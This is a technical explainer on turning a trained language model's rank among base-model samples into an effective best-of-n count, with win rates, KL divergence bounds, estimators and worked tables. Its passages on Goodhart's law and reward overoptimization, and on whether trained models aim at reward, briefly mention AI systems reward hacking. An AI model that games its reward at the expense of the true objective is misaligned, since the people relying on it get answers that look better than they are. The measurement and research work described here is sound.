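# Converting a policy's rank among base-model samples into an effective best-of-n count

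## Base models, rewards, percentiles and best-of-n sampling

An effective best-of-n count measures how strongly training has selected for high-scoring answers. It is the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model, keeping only the best, to match a typical answer from the trained model. If a trained model's answer to a prompt outscores 98 of 100 answers from the same model before training, a reasonable estimate of the count is about 49, because the best of 49 earlier answers would outscore one further draw 49 times in 50, or 98% of the time.

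Researchers also commonly measure selection with KL divergence and bits of optimization, and the figures often differ. Understanding when and why they differ requires some vocabulary.

### The model before and the model after

The *base model*, or reference policy, is whichever model the training under study starts from, and its answers are the standard of comparison. Many people use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has only been pretrained and merely continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues into unrelated internet text, while a model with further training answers the same prompt in two clean sentences. Almost any tidy answer would rank near the top against the first model's samples, so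 readers need to know which model supplied the samples to interpret an effective best-of-n count.

A *policy* is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. If a model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, those probabilities are its policy on that prompt. The base model is a policy, and so is any procedure that draws several answers from it and returns one.

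A *reward* is a score used to rank answers to a prompt, say 2.1 for one answer and 0.1 for another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model that predicts those choices. They then start from the base model, sample answers, score them with the reward model and adjust the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The resulting network is the trained policy.

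In a 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, Hilton and Gao call the reward model's score a proxy objective. It stands in for the true objective, such as how helpful or accurate an answer is, which people can establish only by careful checking. An answer could rank above 98% of base-model answers on the proxy but above only 60% of them according to careful judges. Each percentile, and the best-of-n count calculated from it, therefore applies only to the reward used for the ranking.

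### Percentile and win rate

The *percentile* of an answer, written u, is the share of base-model answers to the same prompt that score below it, counting each tie as half. If 98 answers score below it and 2 score above, u is 0.98. If 90 score below, 6 tie and 4 score above, u is 0.93.

Ties matter most when the model has few distinct answers. A toy model in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has three: poor (probability 0.3), middling (0.6) and good (0.1). Nothing scores below the poor answer, so its percentile is half of 0.3, or 0.15. The middling answer gets 0.3 plus half of 0.6, or 0.60, and the good one gets 0.95. (The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which do not follow from its own formula.) A *point mass* is an answer, or a set of tied answers, with a noticeable probability. Several formulas work well only when there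 are no point masses.

For long free-form answers, ties in reward are usually rare, so the percentiles of the base model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that a base-model answer has a 30% chance of landing at or below the 30% mark because the mark is defined as the reward that 30% of base-model answers do not exceed. One base-model answer in 50 therefore lands in the top 2%, whatever the prompt or the scale of the reward.

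The *win rate* of a policy is the chance that its answer beats a base-model answer to the same prompt, again with ties as half. If a trained model wins 70 comparisons out of 100, ties 10 and loses 20, its win rate is 75%. It equals the policy's mean percentile, and the proof takes one line. Write y for the policy's answer, y′ for the base model's and r for the reward:

win rate = P(r(y′) < r(y)) + ½ P(r(y′) = r(y)) = average over y of [share of y′ below y + ½ share tied with y] = average of u(y)

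All that happens is that one fixes the policy's answer first, takes its chance of winning against a random opponent, and averages afterwards. Both Beirami and colleagues and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove this with the half-count for ties. In the toy model, the base model's win rate against itself comes out as 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.50, as it should. (The misprinted percentiles would give 0.635.)

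A mean percentile does not show the spread. A policy whose answers all sit at the 75th percentile has the same win rate as one that alternates between the 50th percentile and the very top. Converting percentiles into a best-of-n count therefore requires choosing which statistic of the percentiles the count should match.

Sampling error is also a problem, and it is worst near the top percentiles, where the interesting answers are. If an answer beats 98 of 100 samples, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true percentile runs from about 93% to 99.8%, which corresponds to roughly 13 to 400 tries. The error is larger with smaller sets. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with 30 stored base-model answers, where an answer whose true percentile is 0.99 beats all 30 about 74% of the time and is therefore recorded as 1. If training reuses the same stored set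 throughout, the error is fixed and never averages out.

### Best-of-n, threshold selection and KL divergence

*Best-of-n* sampling means drawing n answers from the base model and returning the one with the highest reward. If four answers score 0.3, 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, best-of-4 returns the one that scored 1.2. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights, but it can compete with methods that do. In WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, best-of-64 outperformed the model trained with reinforcement learning. Hilton and Gao add that this may be partly because the 64 attempts visited many more websites.

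*Threshold selection*, which Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat", fixes a top fraction q in advance and samples until an answer falls inside it. If q is one tenth, this takes ten draws on average, and every answer returned is in the top tenth. Best-of-10 also takes ten draws, but about 35% of the time none of them is in the top tenth.

Both procedures change how likely each answer is, and *KL divergence* measures the size of that change. It is the average, over answers the policy gives, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the base model's. The result is in *nats* with natural logarithms and in *bits* with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If every answer a policy gives is twice as likely as it was under the base model, the KL divergence is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

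In the three-answer model, best-of-2 returns the poor answer only when both draws are poor, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Policy | Poor | Middling | Good | Win rate | KL (nats) | KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Threshold selection, top tenth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 3.32 |

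The KL divergence of threshold selection is log(1/q), which here is log 10. Best-of-n's KL divergence has a different formula and grows roughly as log n.

### Why people want a count of tries

Raw rewards are hard to interpret. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, whether the scores are 2.1 and 0.1 or 102.1 and 100.1. A single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning by itself, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. An outsider learns almost nothing from hearing that training raised the mean reward from 1.3 to 4.1. It is more informative to say that the answers now look like the best of 49 from the old model, because an outsider can picture that and could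 get similar answers by sampling the old model 49 times as much.

Doubling every reward, or applying any other function that preserves their order, also leaves the count unchanged, because best-of-n still picks the same answer. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to get the order right for optimization. Sriraman and Block go further and doubt whether a meaningful numerical reward exists when the only evidence for it is pairwise comparisons.

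The drawback of ignoring scale is that an answer slightly better than 98% of the base model's answers gets the same percentile as one vastly better than the same 98%. Sriraman and Block construct cases with unbounded rewards in which the reward model misjudges an arbitrarily small share of pairs, but the expected true reward still falls short by an arbitrarily large amount. If a few answers matter far more than the rest, a rank-based measure won't reflect that.

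Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, disagree about whether trained networks push hard towards extreme outcomes or settle for good ones. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that very capable learned policies will not in general aim at reward. The claim covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network according to the reward its outputs earn and use no model of the environment to plan ahead. Others on Turner's side ask why a network could not become very capable while earning a decent amount of reward, well short of the maximum. A reply in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* holds that a learning algorithm that cannot plan can still produce a system that plans for reward, as evolution produced people who play Go to win.

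An effective best-of-n count measures how unusual a network's answers would be for the base model. The base model would fairly often match an answer that looks like the best of 50 by luck, but very rarely one that looks like the best of ten billion. Both sides of the debate could use this number, but it cannot settle what the network is aiming at. Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, explains that different motivations can produce identical behaviour. A low count would fit equally well a network that settles for good answers or one that aims at the maximum and is bad at reaching it.

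### Rank, KL divergence and bits of optimization

This report distinguishes three quantities. *Rank* is where a policy's answers fall in the base model's own ordering, and it can be stated as a percentile, a win rate or an effective best-of-n count. *KL divergence* is how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's, for any reason. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines *bits of optimization* as log₂(1/p), where p is the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the top 2% scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. People also quote KL divergence in bits, but it is a different quantity from bits of optimization.

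Suppose training leaves a model that always gives one particular answer, which the base model would give once in a million tries and which sits at the 98th percentile of reward. By rank it looks like the best of about 49 samples, or 5.6 bits of optimization, but its KL divergence from the base model is about 20 bits. Both figures are correct. They differ because most of the change from the base model consisted of making the model repeat itself, which the reward ranking does not measure. A model that learns to open every reply with the same stock phrase also increases its KL divergence, even if the phrase doesn't affect the reward model's score.

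The gap also appears in real cases. Hilton and Gao report that in settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same KL divergence, but this doesn't show that the trained model's summaries were as good as the best of 60,000.

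## From a percentile to a best-of-n count

If no two answers tie on reward, an exact formula gives the percentiles that best-of-n sampling produces. A real policy rarely fits the formula perfectly for any n, so the count depends on which statistic you match. For policies with the same win rate, this choice can change the count by a factor of two or more.

### The percentiles that best-of-n produces

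The percentiles of base-model answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a single draw lands at or below t with probability t. The best of n draws lands at or below t only if all n of them do. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(u ≤ t) = t^n

With n = 9, for example, the winner falls at or below the 80th percentile with probability 0.8^9, or about 13%. Differentiating t^n gives the density, n·u^(n−1), which shows where the winning answers concentrate. The density is flat for n = 1 and a straight line rising from 0 to 2 for n = 2. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of all winners are above the 99th percentile.

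The mean percentile is the integral of u·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues give an argument for the same figure that needs no calculus. Draw n+1 answers from the base model, hand n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent. Each of the n+1 is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins n times out of n+1. (Ties pull this figure down slightly.)

### Four ways back to n

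Any statistic of the percentiles that rises with n can be turned around to give a count. Four are convenient:

| Statistic of the policy's percentiles | Its value under best-of-n | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, m | n/(n+1) | m/(1 − m) |
| Median, M | 2^(−1/n) | ln 2 / (−ln M) |
| Mean of ln u | −1/n | 1 / (−mean of ln u) |
| Mean of −ln(1 − u) | H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | the n whose H_n equals it |

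The mean is the easiest to obtain because it is the win rate. A model that wins 90% of comparisons has a count of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The median formula comes from setting t^n equal to one half and solving for n.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of n, the value that makes the observed percentiles most probable, is −1 divided by the mean of ln u, where u is an answer's percentile written as a fraction. For k answers, the log-likelihood is k·ln n + (n − 1)·(sum of ln u). Its derivative with respect to n is k/n + (sum of ln u), which is zero when n = −k/(sum of ln u).

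For base-model answers, −ln(1 − u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment. The best of n answers corresponds to the last of n bulbs to fail. With n bulbs burning, the first failure takes 1/n on average, the next takes 1/(n−1), and so on, up to 1 for the last. These waiting times add up to the harmonic number H_n, which is therefore the mean of −ln(1 − u) for the best of n answers. If the mean is m, then n is approximately e^(m − 0.577) − 0.5, which is accurate to about two decimal places for counts of 5 or more.

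If the policy is best-of-n, all four routes converge on the same number and differ only in how many answers they need for a given precision. With 100 answers from a best-of-9 policy and exactly known percentiles, the standard error is about 0.9 for both the maximum-likelihood count and the count from the mean, 1.2 for the harmonic route and 1.3 for the median. The count from the win rate is therefore almost as precise as the theoretically best estimate.

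An occasional bad answer also affects the routes differently. Suppose one answer in 100 from that best-of-9 policy is garbled and lands at the 1st percentile. The count from the mean drops from 9 to 8.2, while the maximum-likelihood count drops to 6.4, because the logarithm of a number near zero is very negative. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a Google DeepMind method for training a model to imitate its own best-of-n output, uses the log percentile as the training reward. It notes that the shape of this reward pushes a model to avoid bad answers more than to find excellent ones. An evaluator who cares mostly about the top of the range would do better with −ln(1 − u), for which the count drops only to 8.7.

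### Three policies with the same win rate

The choice of route matters only when the policy isn't best-of-n. The three policies below all beat the base model 90% of the time. The first is best-of-9, the second draws evenly from the top 20% of base-model answers, and the third always answers at exactly the 90th percentile.

| Policy | From the mean | From the median | From mean ln u | From mean −ln(1 − u) |
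|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Even over the top 20% | 9 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Always at 0.9 | 9 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |

For the policy that always answers at 0.9, the median is 0.9 and the count from it is ln 2 / 0.105, or 6.6. Best-of-9 has the same mean but a higher median, 0.926, because its mean is lowered by occasional poor draws that the other two policies never produce. The harmonic route also gives both of these policies a count below 9, because it gives more weight to very high percentiles, which they reach less often than best-of-9 does. Best-of-9 reaches the top 1% of the base model's range about 8.6% of the time, compared with 5% for the policy spread over the top 20% and 0% for the constant policy.

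Each of these figures is the correct answer to a different question, and the differences between them are evidence that the policy's percentiles do not follow a best-of-n distribution. A more direct check is to raise every percentile to the power of the estimated n. If the percentiles do follow that distribution, the results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the constant policy, every result is 0.39.

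Shapes of the percentile distribution correspond loosely to different kinds of optimizer. A successful maximizer's percentiles cluster near 1, and the measured count is limited only by the number of base-model answers available for comparison. A satisficer accepts any answer that is good enough. If it takes the first acceptable answer, its percentiles are spread evenly above a threshold, with none below it. If it has one habitual acceptable answer, they form a spike. Best-of-n produces a curve that rises all the way to 1, with a thin tail of mediocre answers. A small sample can distinguish some of these shapes. For example, 21 answers, all above the 80th percentile, would be enough to reject best-of-9 at the 5% level. Like the count, the shape describes the policy's output rather than its aim.

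The count also does not measure how many draws were made. Sampling until an answer falls in the top 20% takes five draws on average, yet the count computed from the mean percentile is 9. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) derives the general relation. Stopping at a well-chosen threshold reaches a mean percentile of 1 − 1/(2N) with N draws on average, and no rule for sampling the base model can do better with the same average number of draws. An average of N draws with a good stopping rule therefore reaches the same mean percentile as 2N − 1 draws without one, because the rule stops sampling once a good answer has turned up.

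Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each base-model probability by an exponential function of the reward (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Sessa and colleagues show that this solution coincides with best-of-n if the reward is the log percentile and the penalty has weight 1/(n − 1). With other rewards, the two differ but can be close. For example, if the reward is the percentile itself and the win rate is 90%, the four counts range from 8.8 to 9.6.

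If the rewards instead follow a normal distribution, the exponential weighting shifts the distribution upwards without changing its width. A shift of 1.81 standard deviations gives a 90% win rate, and the counts are 9 from the mean, 19 from the median, 7.8 from the mean log percentile and 24 from the harmonic route. This pattern is the opposite of the satisficer's. The policy has both more excellent answers and more poor ones than best-of-9. Even perfectly executed standard training can therefore give counts that differ threefold, so anyone reporting a single count should name the statistic behind it.

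### Composition, fractional counts and counts below 1

Taking the best of m answers from a best-of-n policy is equivalent to best-of-mn of the original model, a convenient property that few other policies share. The winner lands at or below t only if all m answers do, which has probability (t^n)^m = t^(mn). For example, taking the best of 5 answers, each already the best of 10, is the same as taking the best of 50.

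Sessa and colleagues built a training method on this. Their model learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a reference copy of itself, the reference then catches up with the model, and the process repeats. Ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024, although each step needs only a best-of-2 comparison. In their summarization experiments, the reward kept rising with this method but levelled off when they trained towards a fixed best-of-4, 8 or 16.

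The counts from successive training stages can safely be multiplied when both stages have the best-of-n shape and use the same reward. For example, if one stage has a count of 10 against the base model and the next has a count of 5 against the stage before, the overall count is 50. For other policies, the product can be wrong. The policy spread over the top 20% has a count of 9, computed from its mean percentile, so multiplication predicts that taking the best of 10 of its answers gives a count of 90. The mean percentile is then 0.982, which is a count of 54. For the policy that always answers at the 90th percentile, taking the best of 10 doesn't change the count.

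Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, provide a real example, from image generation. They took a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and versions of it that had been through reinforcement learning, and generated 128 images for each of 800 difficult prompts. An automatic score measured how well each image matched its description. For one training method, called AWM, the comparison with the original model looks like this:

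| Images to choose from | Original model | After AWM training | Original model's n for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.204 | about 3 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.324 | about 8 |
| 16 | 0.405 | 0.439 | about 22 |
| 128 | 0.606 | 0.581 | about 94 |

(The last column interpolates between the published scores.) On single images, the trained model looks like best-of-3. If it had a best-of-3 distribution, the best of 128 of its images would match the best of about 384 from the base model, but it only matches the best of about 94. No policy with a best-of-n distribution and n above 1 could fall behind the base model like this, even if n varied from prompt to prompt. Wang and Ying trace the reversal to the trained model's rare best images, which had lower rewards than the base model's, although its typical images had higher ones. The count of 3 is accurate for single images but doesn't predict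 how the model behaves under further selection.

The count n does not have to be a whole number, because t^n defines a proper distribution for any positive n. Beirami and colleagues use this extension for n above 1, but remark that it may not be obvious how to sample from it. When percentiles are known, one can draw a base-model answer, accept it with probability u^(n−1), where u is its percentile as a fraction, and otherwise draw again. For n = 2.5 this takes 2.5 draws on average.

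Randomizing the number of draws gives a slightly lower effective count than always using the average number. Khalaf and colleagues study a procedure that draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra answers. With an average of eight extra draws, or nine in total, their formula gives a mean percentile of 0.891, which corresponds to a count of 8.1. The count is below nine because runs with few draws lower the mean percentile more than runs with many draws raise it.

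A count below 1 means that the policy does worse than the base model on the reward used for ranking. This can easily happen when training optimizes one reward and the evaluator ranks answers by another. A mean percentile of one third, for example, gives n = 0.5. By the composition rule, the best of two answers from such a policy would be as good as one from the base model. The scale isn't symmetrical, however. Choosing the *worst* of two base-model answers also gives a mean percentile of one third, and so a count of 0.5, but its mean log percentile gives a count of 0.67.

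### Error near the top

The formula m/(1 − m) becomes very steep as m approaches 1. Percentiles of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 give counts of 49, 99 and 199, so half a percentage point can double the count. A small error in the mean percentile produces an error about (n+1)² times as large in the count n. With a 99% win rate over 10,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the count still runs from about 83 to 123.

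The problem is worse for a single answer. If a fixed answer beats all of 1,000 base-model samples, its observed percentile is 1 and the formula gives an infinite count. But if a share p of base-model answers is better, the chance that none of them appears in 1,000 samples is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, then, the answer is in about the top 0.3%, so the data only support a count of at least about 333. Showing that it is in the top 0.01% would take about 30,000 samples.

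One such answer is also weak evidence about the policy that produced it. Even if its percentile were known to be exactly 0.98, a policy of the best-of-n shape could plausibly have produced it with n anywhere from 1.3 to 183. The figure of 49 therefore describes only that answer, and estimating the policy's effective n requires many answers.

Methods that use the percentile during training face a further difficulty when they estimate it from few base-model samples. Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples per prompt in training and 32 in evaluation, and warn that larger n makes the target more sensitive to errors. When n is large, one chance loss can greatly change how training treats an answer. If it beats 15 of 16 samples instead of all 16, its best-of-4 weight falls by a factor of 1.2, but its best-of-64 weight falls by a factor of 58.

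The method of converting ranks into percentiles also matters. Jacobson and colleagues worked with pools of 960 answers per prompt and gave the answer ranked k-th from the bottom a percentile of k/961 rather than k/960. Without ties, this is an unbiased estimate of the answer's true percentile, and best-of-n draws from the pool have an average percentile of exactly n/(n+1), whatever the pool's size. The top answer in the pool also gets a count of 960 instead of infinity. This convention is sensible, but it makes the top answer's count reflect the pool's size as much as the answer's quality.

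The mean log percentile can be estimated without estimating any percentiles. The method uses an identity about waiting times that Beirami and colleagues prove while studying threshold selection. For each answer from the policy, the procedure draws base-model answers until one scores lower. It records 0 if that happens on the first draw, 1 if on the second, 1 + 1/2 if on the third, and so on through the harmonic numbers. The average of these records is an unbiased estimate of minus the mean log percentile, and its reciprocal is the best-of-n count. For a best-of-9 policy, the average should be 1/9, and the procedure needs only about 1.1 base-model draws per answer. Drawing until a base-model answer scores higher estimates the mean of −ln(1 − u) instead, but needs far more draws for good answers, about 1,000 for an answer at the 99.9th percentile.

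### Averaging over prompts

Everything so far applies to one prompt, or to prompts with the same count. But training helps much more on some prompts than on others. In Wang and Ying's image experiments, all four training methods substantially improved single images for the simpler descriptions but made little difference for the most complex ones.

Suppose training does nothing on half the prompts (n = 1) and has the effect of best-of-99 on the other half. The mean percentiles are 0.5 and 0.99, which average to 0.745, and the pooled count is 0.745/0.255 = 2.9. Neither half of the prompts looks anything like best-of-3. The other routes give very different results from the same data:

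| Method | Count |
|---|---|
| Pooled mean log percentile | 2.0 |
| Pooled mean percentile | 2.9 |
| Pooled mean of −ln(1 − u) | 11.8 |
| Pooled median | 20 |
| Average of the two prompts' counts | 50 |

The win rate can't exceed 1, so prompts where training worked very well can't make up for those where it did nothing. The count computed from the pooled mean percentile is at most the average of the separate counts, and is well below it when the counts vary widely. The pooled mean log percentile gives the harmonic mean of the counts, which is lower still.

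The remedy is to calculate a count for each prompt and report the distribution of the counts, or at least their geometric mean, which is about 10 in this example. This requires several answers per prompt. With k answers, the maximum-likelihood count has a relative error of roughly 1/√k and is too high on average by a factor of k/(k − 1), or 25% with five answers. Multiplying by (k − 1)/k removes the bias. With only one answer per prompt, separate counts can't be estimated reliably, and the pooled figure is best presented as a win rate in different units.

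### Matching the mean reward instead

One can also find the n at which best-of-n has the same mean reward as the trained policy, without using percentiles. This requires a curve of mean reward against n for the base model. Running best-of-n many times for each n is a wasteful way to estimate the curve, because each data point uses n answers that are then discarded.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a better estimator in an appendix. Draw N answers to a question once and sort them from worst to best. Then, for any n up to N, average the best-of-n result over every possible subset of n answers. There is no need to list the subsets. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, so its weight is

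C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is unbiased, and the same N answers serve for every n.

Four answers with rewards −0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2 form six pairs. The higher reward is 1.2 in three pairs, 0.8 in two and 0.3 in one, so the estimate for n = 2 is (3 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3)/6 = 0.92. For n = 1, 3 and 4 the estimates are 0.45, 1.10 and 1.20. A trained policy with a mean reward of 1.0 on this question would have an effective n of about 2.5, by linear interpolation between n = 2 and n = 3. N should be several times larger than the n of interest, because at n = N there is only one subset and the estimate is a single maximum.

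Nakano and colleagues used the estimator with two reward models, one to choose the answer and a separately trained one to score that answer. This helped them predict human preferences for n up to 64, though they expected its estimates to become too optimistic for larger n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops an estimator for logged data that also reuses one pool of samples for different values of n.

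When one reward picks the answer and another scores it, the score may rise and then fall as n grows, so more than one n may match a trained model. In one case, Gui and colleagues had a reward model choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. A trained model with accuracy between those two levels could match two values of n, and one with accuracy above the peak would match none.

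Mean reward also brings back the dependence on scale that percentiles avoid. Jacobson and colleagues report a typical spread within a prompt of 0.005 to 0.01 for one public reward model and 0.6 to 1.0 for two others. Multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the count, but a transformation that stretches only the high scores does. If the spread varies between prompts, the prompts with the widest spread dominate the average.

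If rewards are roughly normal, you can estimate the count from the policy's mean reward. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates how far the best of n normal draws lies above the mean: 1.16 standard deviations for n = 5, 1.27 for n = 6, 1.49 for n = 9 and 2.50 for n = 99. A policy whose mean reward is 1.2 standard deviations above the base model's therefore has a count between 5 and 6. Of the three policies with a 90% win rate, best-of-9 has a count of 9 on this measure, the one spread over the top 20% has 7.7, and the one always at the 90th percentile has 6.2.

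The values rise slowly with n, so small errors in reward matter here too. Going from 2.5 to 2.6 standard deviations raises the count from 98 to 130.

The normal shortcut makes it possible to estimate counts larger than the pool of samples. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) does this by assuming that the upper tail of the rewards is normal and fitting its mean and spread. The estimate then depends on whether the assumption holds in a region the samples barely reach. Gui and colleagues prove that the rewards of the top share δ of answers have little effect on the best-of-n curve until n is around 1/δ, so two base models could look identical up to best-of-100 and differ greatly at best-of-10,000. Gui and colleagues advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

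## The KL divergence formula for best-of-n and why it is an upper bound

KL divergence offers another route to an effective best-of-n count. One measures how far training has moved the policy from the base model, then finds the n for which best-of-n sampling would move it equally far. The conversion relies on this formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, in nats:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

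The formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, though for several years researchers applied it to language models as if it were exact. The difference between the bound and the true value is negligible for long free-form answers but can be very large for short factual ones.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose first that no answer has noticeable probability and that rewards never tie. The base model's percentiles then have density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and best-of-n's have density n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the winning answers:

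KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) × (mean of ln u)

The mean of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n, which gives the formula.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, one nat less than the log n that Hilton and Gao remark one might naively guess. The guess comes from treating best-of-n as something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. Threshold selection from the top 1/n has a KL divergence of exactly log n, since it makes every answer it can return n times as likely. Best-of-n reaches a multiplier of n only at the very top of the range. For an answer that beats a fraction u of base-model samples, the multiplier is close to n·u^n when n is large. Among winning answers, u^n is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its natural logarithm averages −1, which accounts for the one-nat difference.

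| n | log n (nats) | KL from the formula (nats) | KL from the formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 5.24 | 7.56 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

A KL divergence converts back to a count n through the equation log n + 1/n = KL + 1. Above about 3 nats, n ≈ e^(KL+1) is close enough. Half a nat corresponds to an n of 3.3 and one nat to 6.3. An error of 0.1 nats changes the count by roughly 10%, except for very small counts, so this conversion avoids the extreme sensitivity of the win-rate conversion at win rates near 1.

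The (n − 1)/n term subtracted from log n also affects the comparison with threshold selection. Selecting from the top 20% and best-of-9 both win 90% of comparisons, but the KL divergence is 1.61 nats for the first and only 1.31 for the second. At the same win rate, threshold selection needs fewer draws but has a higher KL divergence.

### How the formula spread

The earliest use of the formula that Beirami and colleagues cite is in OpenAI's 2020 research on learning to summarize from human feedback. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, adds WebGPT to the list of works that treated the formula as exact. The formula is attractive because it requires only n, while computing the KL divergence directly requires averaging over an enormous set of possible texts.

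Hilton and Gao popularized the formula in their 2022 post, with the condition that the distribution have no point masses. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit cannot satisfy this condition, because it has finitely many possible answers and each has positive probability. In practice, this matters only if those probabilities are too large to ignore.

Later work mostly dropped the condition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They studied how the gold score changed as they optimized against the proxy, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Beirami and colleagues include this paper and the OpenAI post among six works that treat the formula as an equality. They call the small-probability assumption implicit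 in Hilton and Gao's derivation, which is a little harsh, because the post states the condition in its strict form.

If the formula overstates the KL divergence of best-of-n, a plot of reward against KL divergence places best-of-n too far to the right. Beirami and colleagues conclude that the true trade-off between reward and KL divergence is at least as good as in the published curves. Hilton and Gao had already found best-of-n more efficient than reinforcement learning at small KL divergences, and correcting the overestimate can only strengthen that finding.

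### The exact probabilities and the proof

The correction circulated from 2024 and appeared at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2025. Beirami and colleagues start from the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer y. Let F(y) be the share of base-model answers that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same reward, then

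P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, and the second is the chance that they all score lower. For best-of-2 in the three-answer model, the true KL divergence is 0.145 nats, compared with 0.193 from the formula.

We can see why the formula is always at least as large as the true value by arranging the answers as blocks on a line from 0 to 1, from worst to best, with each block as wide as its answer's base-model probability. Drawing from the base model is the same as choosing a random point on the line and returning the answer whose block contains it. Best-of-n chooses n random points and returns the answer whose block contains the rightmost one.

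The rightmost point has density n·v^(n−1) at position v, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Every position within a block gives the same answer, so the answer's multiplier is the average of n·v^(n−1) across the block. Because x·log x is convex, this averaging cannot increase the KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the output. The formula also counts the rightmost point's tendency to fall near the right-hand end of its block, which doesn't affect the output.

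The proof also shows that the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is exactly a weighted sum over the blocks. Each block's term is the KL divergence of the rightmost point's distribution, given that it lands in that block, from the uniform distribution over the block. Its weight is the probability that best-of-n returns the corresponding answer.

### The coin example

The simplest example in Beirami and colleagues is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The true KL divergence is log 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. As n grows, the divergence rises towards log 2, or 0.693 nats, but never exceeds it.

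The better answer beats the worse one and ties with itself, so its percentile is 0.75, and the win rate can't exceed that. A win rate of 0.75 converts to a count of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

| Actual n | Win rate | Count from win rate | True KL | Count from true KL | KL from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 1.7 | 0.131 | 1.7 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.719 | 2.6 | 0.459 | 3.1 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.7495 | 2.99 | 0.685 | 4.3 | 1.403 |
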